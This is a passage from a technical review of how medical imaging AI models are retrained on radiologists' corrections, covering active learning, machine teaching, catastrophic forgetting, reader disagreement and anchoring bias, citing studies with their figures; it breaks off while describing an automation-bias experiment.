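Uncertainty scores require a model that has already learned something about the task, and no such model exists before the first labels. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. The nnActive experiments avoided it by ensuring that the starting set had at least two patches of every structure, which a team with no labels could not do as reliably.

The usual solution is to take features from a large model trained on other images and use them to choose a diverse set of scans. *MedCAL-Bench* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 14 such models, seven selection rules and seven medical datasets. Most combinations could beat random selection on most datasets, but the best combination varied a great deal. On CT slices of the spleen, random selection gave an average Dice score of 0.616. The core-set rule, which looks for a small sample that represents the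 whole collection, scored 0.683 with features from the Segment Anything family but 0.479 with features from DINO, another family of general-purpose models.

The developers of a new product would not know in advance which of these results to expect, because finding out requires labels they don't yet have. Features from models trained on medical images did not consistently beat features from general models. One of the seven rules prioritizes scans that fall between groups, and on 3D scans it often selected slices with little or nothing to outline. Zhu, Ma and colleagues conclude that random selection "is still a strong competitor".

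Levy, Assayag and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results from clustering in *From Cold Start to Active Learning*. Their method chooses the number of groups automatically and takes more scans from larger groups. On one set of chest X-rays, it raised the Dice score from 0.928 with random selection to 0.950 and reduced the largest distance between the model's outline and the correct one from 14.2 to 9.4 mm. On brain scans, the first round hardly changed the Dice score.

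The cold start matters less in a correction loop, because hospitals already use a trained model. It returns when the developers add a new type of finding. A similar problem arises when a hospital buys a new scanner, although the model can still produce uncertainty scores, which may be misleading. In either case, a random sample of the new scans is a sensible start, and it also lets the developers estimate how often the model is wrong.

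### When some scans take longer than others

Some scans take much longer to label than others, although Bangert and colleagues assume that every image takes about the same time. One chest CT may contain a single nodule and another a dozen hazy ones. The second takes longer to label and will often get the higher uncertainty score.

Developers can allow for this by dividing each score by the expected labelling time. Suppose the scan with a dozen nodules has a score of 0.9 and would take 30 minutes, while the scan with one nodule has a score of 0.5 and would take five. The first scores 0.03 per minute and the second 0.10, so the radiologist should start with the simpler scan. The time has to be estimated before anyone opens the scan. The number of AI annotations gives a rough idea, but it leaves out findings the model missed, which can take the longest to correct.

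The nnActive benchmark estimates the work from the number of voxels that belong to a structure, on the grounds that empty background takes almost no time to label. It fits a curve to the results:

gap to a fully trained model ≈ A × e^(−γv),

where v is the number of structure voxels labelled so far and A is the gap at the start. A higher γ means that the gap closes with less work. By this measure predictive entropy was the least efficient method overall, even though it gave the best Dice scores of the five. It chose patches full of structures, which take longer to outline.

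A method can also score well on this measure but produce a worse model. On the liver scans, random selection had a higher γ than ClaSP PE because it chose patches with almost nothing to outline. Radiologists would have finished these patches quickly, but the model would have learned little from them. Random selection ended with a Dice score of 0.524, compared with 0.658 for ClaSP PE.

Voxel counts, like click counts, don't measure time, as Sporring stresses in his review. To compare selection methods properly, researchers would have to time real radiologists.

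Each round also requires computing time. Lüth and colleagues found that smaller batches with more frequent retraining tended to give better results, as did longer training in each round. A developer can therefore use more computing time to save radiologists' time, which is usually worthwhile. But some of the benefit is lost if radiologists have to wait for retraining.

### Machine teaching in theory

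Zhu and colleagues define machine teaching as the reverse of ordinary training. In training, the developers have a dataset and look for a good model. In machine teaching, the teacher already knows what the model should do and looks for the best dataset to produce it:

choose D to minimise TeachingRisk(model) + η × TeachingCost(D), where the model is what the learner produces from D.

D is the set of examples. Teaching risk measures how far the model is from the teacher's goal, and teaching cost could be the number of examples or the hours needed to label them. η sets the relative weight of the two. The goal's teaching dimension is the size of the smallest set that teaches it exactly, which is two in the cut-off example.

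A radiologist who can recognise a nodule on a scan still needs examples to teach a network to do the same, because they could not set its millions of parameters by hand.

The best examples depend on how the learner learns. Suppose a program should learn to multiply every measurement by 1. It uses ridge regression, a standard method that pulls its estimates towards zero, and learns from a single example with input x and answer y:

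estimate = xy / (x² + λ),

where λ sets the strength of the pull. If λ = 1, the honest example x = 1, y = 1 gives an estimate of 0.5, which is wrong. A teacher who knows about the pull can enter y = 2 instead and get the right estimate of 1. But if λ is really 2, the same trick gives 0.67.

A radiologist should never teach this way, because the correction may also end up in the patient's record. Honest teachers can only choose which true examples to show, and they have to choose from real scans, which may not include the ideal ones.

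*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) works out the smallest teaching sets for ridge regression, support vector machines and logistic regression. Deep networks are far harder to analyse, and Zhu and colleagues note that finding the best teaching set can be computationally intractable even for simple learners. They add that one set of examples generally can't be ideal for different learners. Corrections chosen to suit one company's nodule detector may therefore suit another company's detector, or even the same company's next design, less well.

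In radiology, the theory is useful mainly as a guide to what good examples look like. In the cut-off example, the best pair are nearly identical scans with different labels. On a chest CT, the equivalent would be a small nodule and a blood vessel that looks almost the same in cross-section. Such a pair shows the model which difference matters, but its labels must be very reliable.

### Machine teaching in practice

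In *Machine Teaching* (2017), Simard, Amershi and colleagues use the same name for something more practical, which is helping people who know a subject but not machine learning to build models themselves. Their teacher makes mistakes and doesn't know how the model works internally. The teacher finds an example that the current model gets wrong, adds it to the training set and retrains. If the model still gets it wrong, the teacher checks the label and then considers whether the model lacks a concept it needs.

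In Simard and colleagues' main example, the teacher builds a model that recognises web pages with recipes. A search for "source of proteins" might turn up recipes for insects, which the teacher had not thought of. They argue that random selection and uncertainty scores are of little use for discovering rare groups like this. If the model confidently misclassifies insect recipes, their uncertainty scores will be low.

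A radiologist could search for scans in the same way. Someone who knows that nodules behind the heart are easy to miss could search old reports for them and check the model's output on each scan. This would find confident errors that an entropy score ranks last. The nnActive results offer some indirect support, since a rule that used basic knowledge of where structures are was competitive with all five uncertainty scores.

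Simard and colleagues also recommend splitting a concept into parts. If radiologists label nodules as solid, hazy or calcified, the developers can later change the rule to exclude calcified nodules without anyone relabelling a scan. With a single "nodule" label, someone would have to go through all the scans again. Radiologists can also mark ambiguous examples as "don't care" instead of inventing an answer.

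The paper argues for a position without testing it experimentally. Some of its advice transfers poorly to medical images. The people teaching the model can add features by hand, such as whether a page contains the word "recipe", while a deep network learns its own features from the pixels. Simard and colleagues say that labelled data are abundant in computer vision, so better algorithms may matter more there than better teaching. Labelled everyday photographs were abundant, but expert outlines of tumours are still scarce.

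### Why a radiologist is only partly a teacher

Correcting AI annotations in the clinic resembles both active learning and machine teaching, but the choices are divided differently.

| | Active learning | Machine teaching (theory) | Correcting marks in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scan? | The software | The teacher | The reading list, or selection software |
| Who chooses what to mark? | The software | The teacher | The radiologist |
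| Who knows what the learner still gets wrong? | The software, roughly | The teacher | Nobody |

When radiologists open the next scan on the list, they aren't choosing it to teach the model. They do choose which errors to fix in that scan, but usually for the patient's benefit, so the corrections can be a biased sample of the model's errors.

The radiologist also sees only the model's marks on one scan, which don't show whether the model makes the same mistake on other patients or whether the training set already contains 500 corrections of it. Selection software can measure the model's uncertainty across the whole archive, but it misses the confident errors that a radiologist would notice. If the product is locked, both the radiologist and the software choose corrections based on the current version's output, although those corrections will train a later version.

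Sporring describes a further risk with learners that try to infer why the teacher chose an example. A learner that assumes a good teacher always corrects the worst error first can conclude that the unmarked areas are nearly right. This can speed up learning when the assumption is true, but if a hurried radiologist has fixed only what the report needed, the model would treat its remaining errors as correct.

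There is little direct evidence on whether people choose corrections well. Sporring cites a comparison on three datasets using RootPainter, a program that keeps training while people mark its errors. Two annotators, who also co-wrote the study, spent equal time marking errors and outlining everything in the image. Measurements from the resulting models had a squared correlation with the reference values of 0.80 after marking errors and 0.75 after full outlining. The difference was not statistically significant, and two people are too few to show that the methods are equally good.

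Developers could help radiologists teach the model better by telling them which kinds of examples it needs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a learner can request the kind of example that would help it most, even if it doesn't know the answer. In radiology, the software might show that it has 200 corrected nipple shadows but only three hazy nodules, and display a request for more hazy nodules. A radiologist could then flag a suitable scan during normal work.

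## Retraining the model on the corrections

Developers usually retrain a model on radiologists' corrections in batches. Suppose two radiologists have made 400 corrections to a nodule detector's marks, 300 by radiologist A and 100 by radiologist B. The developers would then go through these steps:

1. **Freeze the batch.** They pick a cut-off date and save a fixed copy of the corrections, the scans and the model version behind each mark. Later corrections wait for the next batch. Otherwise nobody could tell which corrections produced the new model.
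2. **Check and merge the labels.** They drop entries that aren't about the image, such as complaints about slow results, look for mistaken corrections, and settle cases where both radiologists corrected the same mark differently. They also remove any patient who appears in the held-out test set.
3. **Mix in old cases** from earlier training sets.
4. **Train** on the mixture.
5. **Save a new version** with its own number, the list of cases and the training settings. The old version stays in clinical use until the new one passes its tests.

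The old cases are necessary because corrections are a lopsided sample. If 350 of the 400 corrections reject false nodules and 50 add missed ones, the model could fit most of them by giving every spot a lower probability, and it would then miss more real nodules. Including marks that radiologists deliberately accepted also helps prevent this.

The developers have to choose the proportions of old and corrected cases. If they simply shuffle the corrected cases in with 20,000 old ones, the corrected cases make up only 2% of the training data and may barely change the model. Training programs process scans in small groups, so the developers could instead put four corrected scans and 16 old ones in every group of 20. By the time the model has been trained on each old case once, it has been trained on each corrected case 12 or 13 times. It may then start to memorise those scans instead of learning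 something that applies to new ones.

### How each kind of correction becomes a training signal

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. For a label, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Suppose the model marks "Nodule, 0.87". If the radiologist accepts the mark, the loss is −ln 0.87 = 0.14. If the radiologist rejects it, the right answer is "no nodule", to which the model assigned a probability of 0.13, so the loss is −ln 0.13 = 2.04. Training shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and a confident mistake changes them much more than a correct mark does.

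| Correction | Training signal |
|---|---|
| Rejected box | A negative example: this spot is not a nodule |
| New label | The new label replaces the old one as the right answer |
| Added finding | A positive example where the model had none |
| Redrawn outline | A right answer for every voxel |
| Scribble on part of an outline | A right answer for the marked voxels only |
| Area marked as irrelevant | The same label, with that area of the image blacked out |

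A rejected box is a valuable negative example because it shows something the model mistakes for a nodule, whereas most of the background in a scan is easy to dismiss. But radiologists sometimes reject a box around a real nodule, and training on that rejection would teach the model to ignore similar nodules. If the reason for a rejection was not recorded, developers may do better to leave that rejection out of the training data.

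Training on scribbles requires a loss that ignores everything the user did not mark. Sporring contrasts RootPainter, which trains on sparse marks and treats the surroundings as unknown, with Cellpose 2.0, a program for outlining cells in microscope images. Cellpose 2.0 has the user complete the whole outline first, so the unmarked areas count as background.

Shaeri, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals*, give a formula for a loss that covers only the corrected region:

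correction loss = (1/|R|) × Σ ℓ(prediction at i, corrected label at i), with the sum over all pixels i in R,

where R is the corrected region, |R| is its number of pixels and ℓ is the loss for one pixel. They multiply the result by a chosen weight and add it to the ordinary loss for the whole image. On a CT slice of 512 × 512 pixels, a scribble of 50 pixels would make up 0.02% of an ordinary average and have almost no influence. With a separate average, its influence depends on the chosen weight. The drawback is that a careless scribble of five pixels counts as much as a careful one of 5,000.

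Shaeri and colleagues, who worked with street scenes, also copied each correction to regions of other images with similar colours and textures. This is reasonable for sky, but on a chest CT, copying "not a nodule" from a blood vessel to a nodule that resembles it could remove real findings from the training set.

Developers need to be similarly careful with boxes. If they treat a scan with one corrected box as fully labelled, any nodule that nobody marked becomes a negative example.

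### IMIL and blacked-out images

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason, such as relying on text printed on the X-ray. Rao, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *IMIL*, tried to prevent this by having radiology residents point out the part of the image that mattered. They used 662 chest X-rays, about half from patients with tuberculosis. They kept 132 for testing and trained the model on the other 530, going through them 100 times.

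After the 70th pass, the software picked the 20 training images that the model had got wrong with the highest confidence. It showed each image to a resident, along with the model's answer, the right answer and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the model. The resident chose the relevant squares on a 4 × 4 grid, the software blacked out the rest, and training continued with the altered images. Each of the three residents spent less than 30 minutes on this, and their choices produced three separate models.

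| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.4% | 0.832 |
| Resident 1 | 84.6% | 0.857 |
| Resident 2 | 83.5% | 0.853 |
| Resident 3 | 82.4% | 0.858 |
| CutOut (random patches blacked out) | 79.7% | 0.817 |
| MixUp (pairs of images blended) | 83.4% | 0.878 |

Rao and colleagues report that altering only 4% of the training set raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. That gain comes from the best of the three residents, and on 132 test images it is five or six more right answers. The team trained only one model for each row of the table, so chance differences between training runs could explain much of the gain. MixUp gained 3.0 points without any clinician and had the highest AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased X-ray above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

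CutOut's poor result is weak evidence that the residents' choices mattered, because CutOut blacked out small patches across the training set instead of most of 20 images. Blacking out random squares on the same 20 images would have been a fairer test. The residents also had to choose a single region even if several were relevant, so some of the blacked-out squares may have contained signs of disease. Rao and colleagues warn that altering too many images could corrupt the data.

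### Starting again, fine-tuning or updating continuously

Developers can train a new model from scratch on all the old and new cases. XpertLoop, a system that Sporring reviews, does this with nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program, each time experts correct another set of outlines. This method takes the most computing time, and developers must still have the old scans and the right to use them. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, cites a finding that retraining on the full history of data is more robust than updating on recent data alone.

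Fine-tuning starts from the existing model's parameters and is much cheaper. Cellpose 2.0 shows how much a good starting point can save. One annotator worked on two kinds of microscope image, five training images of each. The table shows how many cells the annotator had to draw by hand:

| Method | First kind of image | Second kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining between images | 663 | 897 |
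| Retraining after each image, from scratch | 370 | 528 |
| Retraining after each image, from an existing model | 167 | 158 |

Fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's parameters or only some of them. *ReclAIm* (2025), a system for detecting and repairing declines in imaging AI performance, offers four options. Training only the final layer is fast and unlikely to erase old abilities, but the model can't adapt much. Training every layer allows the most change, with the highest risk of losing old abilities. The two compromises are to keep the early layers frozen throughout training or to unfreeze the layers gradually, which takes longer.

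Adjusting all of a model's parameters on a small batch of corrections is risky. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) lists a model for judging whether lung nodules are malignant in which full fine-tuning changes 46,286,401 parameters. Four hundred corrections can't determine that many values, so the model may memorise the corrections. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a separate review with a similar title, describes an experiment with a general CT model. With all the labels, full fine-tuning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.804, compared with 0.779 when the main network was frozen. As the researchers removed labels, the fully fine-tuned model declined more than the frozen one. The review also cites an experiment on microscope slides in which the two approaches did about equally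 well on local data, but the frozen network did better on data from elsewhere.

In continuous updating, the software retrains the model after every correction or every few corrections. This suits a team building a dataset, because each scan can benefit from the work on the previous one. In the clinic, it would remove the safeguard of batching, and a model that changes every day is hard to test. The order of the cases may also matter. Sporring cites simulated experiments in which the order of the images changed both the Dice score and the number of corrections needed. The model in those experiments used finished outlines as context for later images.

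### Crayons and the price of a fast update

Faster updates don't always save the user time. Crayons, a tool from 2003, lets people who can't program teach a computer to recognise things in camera images, such as a hand. The user paints a few pixels as "skin" and a few as "background". The program trains a classifier on these pixels and colours in the rest of the image, and the user paints over the mistakes.

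Sporring reports an experiment in which ten people used Crayons with two learning algorithms, one that fitted the painted pixels faster and one that generalised better. They worked on each task until the classifier agreed with a reference on more than 97.5% of pixels. For skin, the two groups averaged 3 minutes 6 seconds and 3 minutes 51 seconds with the algorithm that generalised better, and 10 minutes 35 seconds and 10 minutes 26 seconds with the one that fitted faster. The groups used the algorithms in opposite orders, so practice can't explain the difference.

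Suppose, for example, that looking at the result and painting corrections takes 13 seconds per round. An algorithm that updates in three seconds but needs 40 rounds takes 640 seconds, while one that updates in six seconds but needs only 12 rounds takes 228 seconds. In the actual experiment, the slower algorithm's advantage was smaller on simpler tasks, and one group recognised paper cards slightly sooner with the faster algorithm. The experiment was small, and its results were reported without margins of error.

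*A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, a companion paper by Fails and Olsen from the same year, emphasised speed instead. They wanted every update to finish within one to three seconds, simplified their algorithm to achieve this, and argued that users make up for a weaker classifier by correcting it sooner. Their five test users took an average of 5 minutes 20 seconds to train a classifier for skin and 39 seconds for a laser spot. Users who painted a little between updates finished sooner than those who painted a lot. But the test did not compare two algorithms, so it can't show that the extra speed was worth a weaker classifier. Frequent feedback probably helps as long as the user doesn't have to keep fixing the same kind of error.

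Quick rounds can also make the model worse overall if they encourage people to make fixes without considering their wider effects. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) gave this warning in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, their study of people improving a program that classifies text by sentiment.

Radiologists reading scans in the clinic do not wait for the model to retrain, so developers of clinical products can let training run overnight or for a week and choose whichever method generalises best.

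### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

Suppose a hospital buys a new CT scanner, and all 400 corrections are to annotations on its scans. After fine-tuning on them, the model may do well on scans from the new scanner but badly on scans from the old one, which the hospital still uses. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the model uses the same parameters for both scanners' images, and training only on the new scanner's images doesn't penalize the model for getting worse on the old scanner's. Developers won't notice the decline if they test only on images from the new scanner.

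The most direct remedy is replay, which means mixing old cases into the new training set, as in the third step of the procedure. For segmentation, an advantage is that the old outlines stay in the training set. But developers can't always keep every old case, because storage costs money and hospitals may not allow their scans to be kept. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) describes substitutes such as synthetic images and numerical summaries of typical cases. It also cites a comparison that found replay and limits on parameter change can both preserve performance, but often need careful tuning.

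If the store can't hold every old case, developers have to choose which to keep. According to *BBR-Net* (2026), most methods choose at random or by simple rules. In *Stable-Drift* (2025), Theofilou, Thota and colleagues first train the model on the new hospital's scans without any protection against forgetting and measure how far the features of each old case move. They then store the slices whose features moved most, spread across patients so that one patient doesn't fill the store. On Covid-19 CT scans from different hospitals, this substantially reduced forgetting compared with plain fine-tuning and random replay. The method needs the old scans, so developers who have already deleted them can't use it.

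Other remedies do not require old scans during the new training. One is to penalise changes to parameters that matter for old cases. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, adds this term to the loss:

penalty = (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)², with the sum over all parameters i,

where θᵢ* is a parameter's old value, θᵢ is its new value, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old predictions depend on it. λ sets the overall strength. Suppose a parameter has an old value of 1, and the new corrections alone would move it to 2, with a loss of (θ − 2)². If λ = 2 and F = 0, it moves all the way to 2. If F = 1, it stops at 1.5, and if F = 9, it stops at 1.1. An unimportant parameter is free to learn from the corrections, while an important one hardly moves.

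Distillation preserves the model's answers rather than its parameters. Developers run the old model on the new scans and add a penalty when the new model's answers differ. If a radiologist has rejected one of the old model's boxes, this penalty would pull the new model back towards the rejected answer, so developers should switch it off wherever a radiologist has made a correction.

*BBR-Net* argues that these penalties work for classification but are less suitable for segmentation, because they don't capture how neighbouring voxels fit together. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026), on heart ultrasound, also favours replay but notes that limited storage makes the choice of cases critical. Both papers propose their own replay methods, so they are not neutral.

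Developers can also freeze the main network and train a small extra module, called an adapter, for each new source of images. *CARL-CXR* (2026) tested this by training a model on MIMIC and then on CheXpert, two large public collections of chest X-rays. Software chose the adapter for each X-ray, since a hospital system may not know which one applies. After training on CheXpert, the model's AUROC on MIMIC had fallen by 0.012. With elastic weight consolidation it fell by 0.133, but *CARL-CXR* froze the main network in that case too, which left few parameters for the penalty to protect. The result is therefore weak evidence of how elastic weight consolidation performs in ordinary fine-tuning.

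These experiments switch abruptly from one collection to another. A normal batch of corrections comes mostly from the same hospital and scanners as the last one, so the model probably forgets less. It may still forget rare findings, which might not appear in a new batch.

### Retraining on triplets

LibreHealth, the open-source system that sends corrected boxes to a retraining service, has to retrain its model on small batches of images. Purkayastha and colleagues write that ordinary fine-tuning on so few images often introduces bias and makes the model worse. They propose few-shot learning, a way of learning from a small number of examples, and cite an experiment by some of the same researchers as evidence that it works.

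In that experiment, Bhimireddy, Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Transfer Learning to improve Chest X-Ray pathology Detection using limited triplets*, started with a model that labels chest X-rays with 14 categories. They retrained it on triplets, each consisting of one X-ray that the model got wrong, one true positive and one true negative. The network turns each X-ray into a list of 128 numbers, so that the program can measure the distance between any two. If the error was a missed finding, training moves it closer to the true positive than to the true negative. If it was a false alarm, training does the reverse. The loss is

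loss = max(0, −y × (x₁ − x₂) + margin),

where x₁ is the distance from the error to the true positive, x₂ is its distance to the true negative, and y is −1 for a missed finding and 1 for a false alarm. Take a missed finding with x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.6 and a margin of 0.2 (invented numbers). The loss is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Once training has changed the distances to 0.4 and 0.7, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

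In a correction loop, radiologists' corrections would supply the errors, and the annotations they deliberately accept would supply the true positives. The true negatives would have to be scans that someone has checked. The loss uses only the label, so moving a box without relabelling it contributes nothing to this kind of training.

Bhimireddy and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 150 triplets and saw an improvement with 150. Training lasted five passes, and training and validation took eight to nine minutes per category, or about two hours for all 14. For lung opacity, PPV rose from 71.83% to 86.14%, and negative predictive value (NPV), the share of the model's negative answers that are right, rose from 28.51% to 61.23%.

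However, the starting figures do not make sense. An NPV of 28.51% means that 71.49% of the X-rays the model labeled negative did have a lung opacity, almost the same share as the 71.83% among those it labeled positive. The model's labels therefore carried almost no information. The same is true of every category, since the original PPV and NPV always add up to between 98.5% and 100.5%. Yet the paper describes the starting model as the best performer in a public competition. For fractures, the PPV was 100% and the NPV was 0%, which is possible only if every X-ray tested showed a fracture.

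According to the paper, the test set consisted of the X-rays the original model had got wrong, apart from those used for training. In that case, the original model's PPV and NPV should both have been zero. Either the description of the test set or the calculation must be wrong, and the paper does not give enough detail to tell which.

A competing few-shot method had about the same PPV and a higher NPV in 12 of the 14 categories, and its overall advantage in NPV was statistically significant. The experiment also couldn't detect whether the retrained model had begun to misread X-rays that the original model got right, because it tested only on the original model's errors. Triplets are a sensible way to use a few corrections, but this experiment is weak evidence that they improve a model.

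### A personal model for each radiologist

The LibreHealth design also trains a personal model for each radiologist on that radiologist's own corrections. The system then merges the models' parameters. Purkayastha and colleagues call this swarm learning, a method in which participants train separately on private data and exchange parameters instead of images.

The simplest way to merge is to average each parameter, weighted by the number of corrections. Suppose one parameter is 0.40 in radiologist A's model, after 300 corrections, and 0.80 in radiologist B's, after 100. The merged value is

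(300 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.80) / (300 + 100) = 200/400 = 0.50.

An unweighted average would be 0.60. Real systems repeat this for millions of parameters.

Personal models could suit harmless differences in preference, such as how large a nodule must be before it is marked. But Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge that a personal model may learn the errors its user regularly makes, along with model errors the user regularly fails to correct. A radiologist who often dismisses faint nodules would end up with software that no longer marks them, although those are the nodules on which a second opinion would help most. Two radiologists could also see different marks on the same scan.

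Having few corrections makes this worse. If 20 radiologists each made an equal share of the 400 corrections, each personal model would have only 20 to learn from. Someone would also have to test 20 models instead of one.

Averaging the models' parameters can reduce errors that differ between people. Suppose A's model draws outlines 2 mm too wide and B's draws them 2 mm too narrow. If outlines changed in proportion to the parameters, an equal average would cancel the errors. An average weighted by number of corrections would still draw outlines 1 mm too wide, because A made three times as many as B. This weighting favours whoever corrects most, who may not be the most accurate.

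Averaging can't correct an error that everyone shares. If both radiologists overlook nodules behind the heart, the merged model may miss them too. Averaging also doesn't resolve real disagreements, since a compromise between two definitions of a tumour's edge may match neither.

Parameters also work in combination, so averaging them one at a time can damage a model. Suppose a model's output depends on the product of two parameters, which are 2 and 2 in one version and −2 and −2 in another. Both products are 4, but averaging the versions gives 0 and 0, whose product is 0. The risk is lower when the personal models start from the same version and are merged often, before their parameters diverge much.

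Purkayastha and colleagues state that the merged model is at least as accurate as one trained centrally on all the data, but they report no measurements. They also suggest comparing the personal models to find blind spots that several radiologists share, which could be useful for teaching. Within one hospital, where all the scans are already in the same PACS, the developers could pool the 400 corrections and train one model. Sharing parameters makes more sense between hospitals that can't share their scans.

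## Wrong, biased and missing corrections

Training treats every correction as the right answer. Random slips do little harm because those in opposite directions roughly cancel out over many scans, but the next version of the model learns mistakes that consistently go in the same direction. It also learns errors that nobody corrects if developers count the untouched marks as correct.

### How much readers disagree

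Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had one radiologist and two radiology residents grade 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. The scale runs from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe), and grade 1 means doubtful. The three readers worked separately and could not see the existing labels. Their agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

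Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The readers' agreement was 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the simpler question of whether the knee was arthritic. Still, 84% of the grades were within one step of each other.

After discussing the disputed cases, the panel put 23 of the 50 knees in grade 1. The public dataset that supplied the X-rays had labelled 25 of the 50 as healthy, and the panel agreed on only six of those. The panel gave higher grades on average, so the two groups of readers may have used different thresholds, and the disagreement doesn't prove the dataset wrong.

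Outlines vary too. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two radiation oncologists with over ten years' experience each outlined the prostate on CT scans of 15 patients. The average Dice score between their outlines was 0.78. Each outlined every scan again at least two weeks later, and their second outlines scored only 0.86 and 0.83 against their first. Much of the disagreement between two experts may therefore come from each expert's own inconsistency.

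Contours vary more with the structure being outlined than with the reader. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies. Without AI, Dice scores ranged from about 0.98 for lungs in some studies to 0.33 for the brachial plexus, a bundle of nerves that runs to the arm.

If only one radiologist reads each scan, developers can't tell from the log whether a correction reflects a model error or a difference of opinion. If one radiologist tightens outlines while another loosens them, retraining pulls the model in opposite directions. Developers can detect these disagreements by having several people mark the same scans, but they then have to combine the annotations.

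A majority vote is the simplest method. A discussion can bring in reasons that a vote leaves out, but its results are not always consistent. In the knee study, some X-rays with identical sets of independent grades received different final grades after discussion.

Several of the studies in the review by Darby and colleagues used an algorithm called STAPLE, which weights readers by their estimated reliability. It guesses the true outline, estimates how often each reader is right about voxels inside and outside it, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the answer settles. Suppose reader A is right about 95% of voxels of either kind, and readers B and C about 70%. A includes a voxel in the tumour, and B and C leave it out. Starting from even odds, the odds that it belongs to the tumour are

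(0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70)² ≈ 3.5 to 1.

The voxel goes in, although a majority vote would have left it out.

STAPLE rates readers by how closely they agree with the others, so if B and C share a bad habit, it may rate them as the reliable ones. Sporring describes a more detailed model that estimates how each reader confuses one label with another, depending on the image and the pixel. This model still rests on assumptions about how readers err, and it can't cleanly separate a mistake from a defensible second interpretation. Another method he cites chooses both the case and the reader, so that each query goes to someone reliable on that kind of case.

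When experts still disagree, it may be better to keep their disagreement in the training labels. If two of three readers call a spot a nodule, developers can train the model towards a probability of 0.67 instead of 1.

### Edited outlines stay close to the draft

Most corrections start from the AI's own proposal, which can pull the result towards itself. Psychologists call this anchoring.

Two months after outlining the prostates by hand, the two oncologists corrected outlines drafted by commercial software. The Dice score between them rose from 0.78 to 0.89. But two people who correct the same draft can agree because they both left the same mistakes in it. Arjmandi and colleagues therefore also compared the outlines, now for 25 patients, with a consensus outline by three experts:

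| Prostate outline | First oncologist | Second oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft, unedited | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AI draft, corrected | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Drawn from scratch | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The corrections closed only about two-thirds of the gap between the draft and what each oncologist drew unaided. The remaining losses of 0.04 and 0.03 were small but statistically significant. The corrected outlines were systematically too small in the middle of the prostate, where the hand-drawn ones tended to be too large. A model retrained on the corrected outlines would probably learn to draw prostates too small. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clear edges, corrected drafts were about as accurate as hand-drawn outlines or slightly better.

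The oncologists may have stopped correcting on purpose because they judged the drafts good enough. That would be reasonable, since treatment plans made from the corrected outlines met the hospital's criteria, but their motive makes no difference to retraining. The comparison is also open to some doubt because the consensus panel included two prostate oncologists. If they were the same two people, the consensus may resemble their own hand-drawn outlines.

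Other experiments found no harm. In *Evaluation of deep learning-based autosegmentation in breast cancer radiotherapy*, 11 experts outlined nine organs in 10 patients. Hand-drawn outlines had an average Dice score of 0.88, and both corrected and uncorrected AI outlines had 0.90. Anchoring on a draft does little damage if the draft is as good as the expert's own work. *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool* tested an older kind of software, which copies outlines from earlier patients. Oncologists accepted 85 of 96 hand-drawn structures and 89 of 96 corrected ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, accept-or-reject ratings might not reveal a difference as small as the one in the prostate study.

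Better evidence is scarce because most researchers have measured agreement. In nearly all the studies that Darby and colleagues reviewed, readers agreed more when they started from a draft, but only the prostate study explicitly tested for automation bias. In one of the others, the Dice score between clinicians outlining the rectum rose from 0.64 to 0.98. The drafts may have been excellent, or the clinicians may have changed them little, since two readers who both accept a draft untouched will always score 1.

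Labels can drift in the same way. Baltay and colleagues also asked 51 high-school students to label the knee X-rays as arthritic or not. The students answered, saw the answer of a model deliberately set to be right only 70% of the time, and could then change their own. Measured against the dataset's labels, they changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones. Almost three-quarters of the net gain came from the 23 X-rays that the panel had found doubtful. The model had learned from labels in the same dataset, so on these X-rays it was moving the students towards the dataset's way of labelling. On the other 27, measured against the panel's labels, the students changed 61 answers to right ones and 40 to wrong ones. Radiologists would presumably be harder to sway than untrained students, but they too have the least evidence to judge by in doubtful cases.

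The most direct remedy is to have people outline some scans from scratch and compare these outlines with corrected AI drafts of the same scans. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* points out that AI outlines look complete and plausible, and suggests highlighting the regions where the model is unsure. This should help with hazy edges, but it could make errors easier to miss where the model is confidently wrong, because it draws the reviewer's attention elsewhere.

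### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested for it in 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a rating of how suspicious it looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

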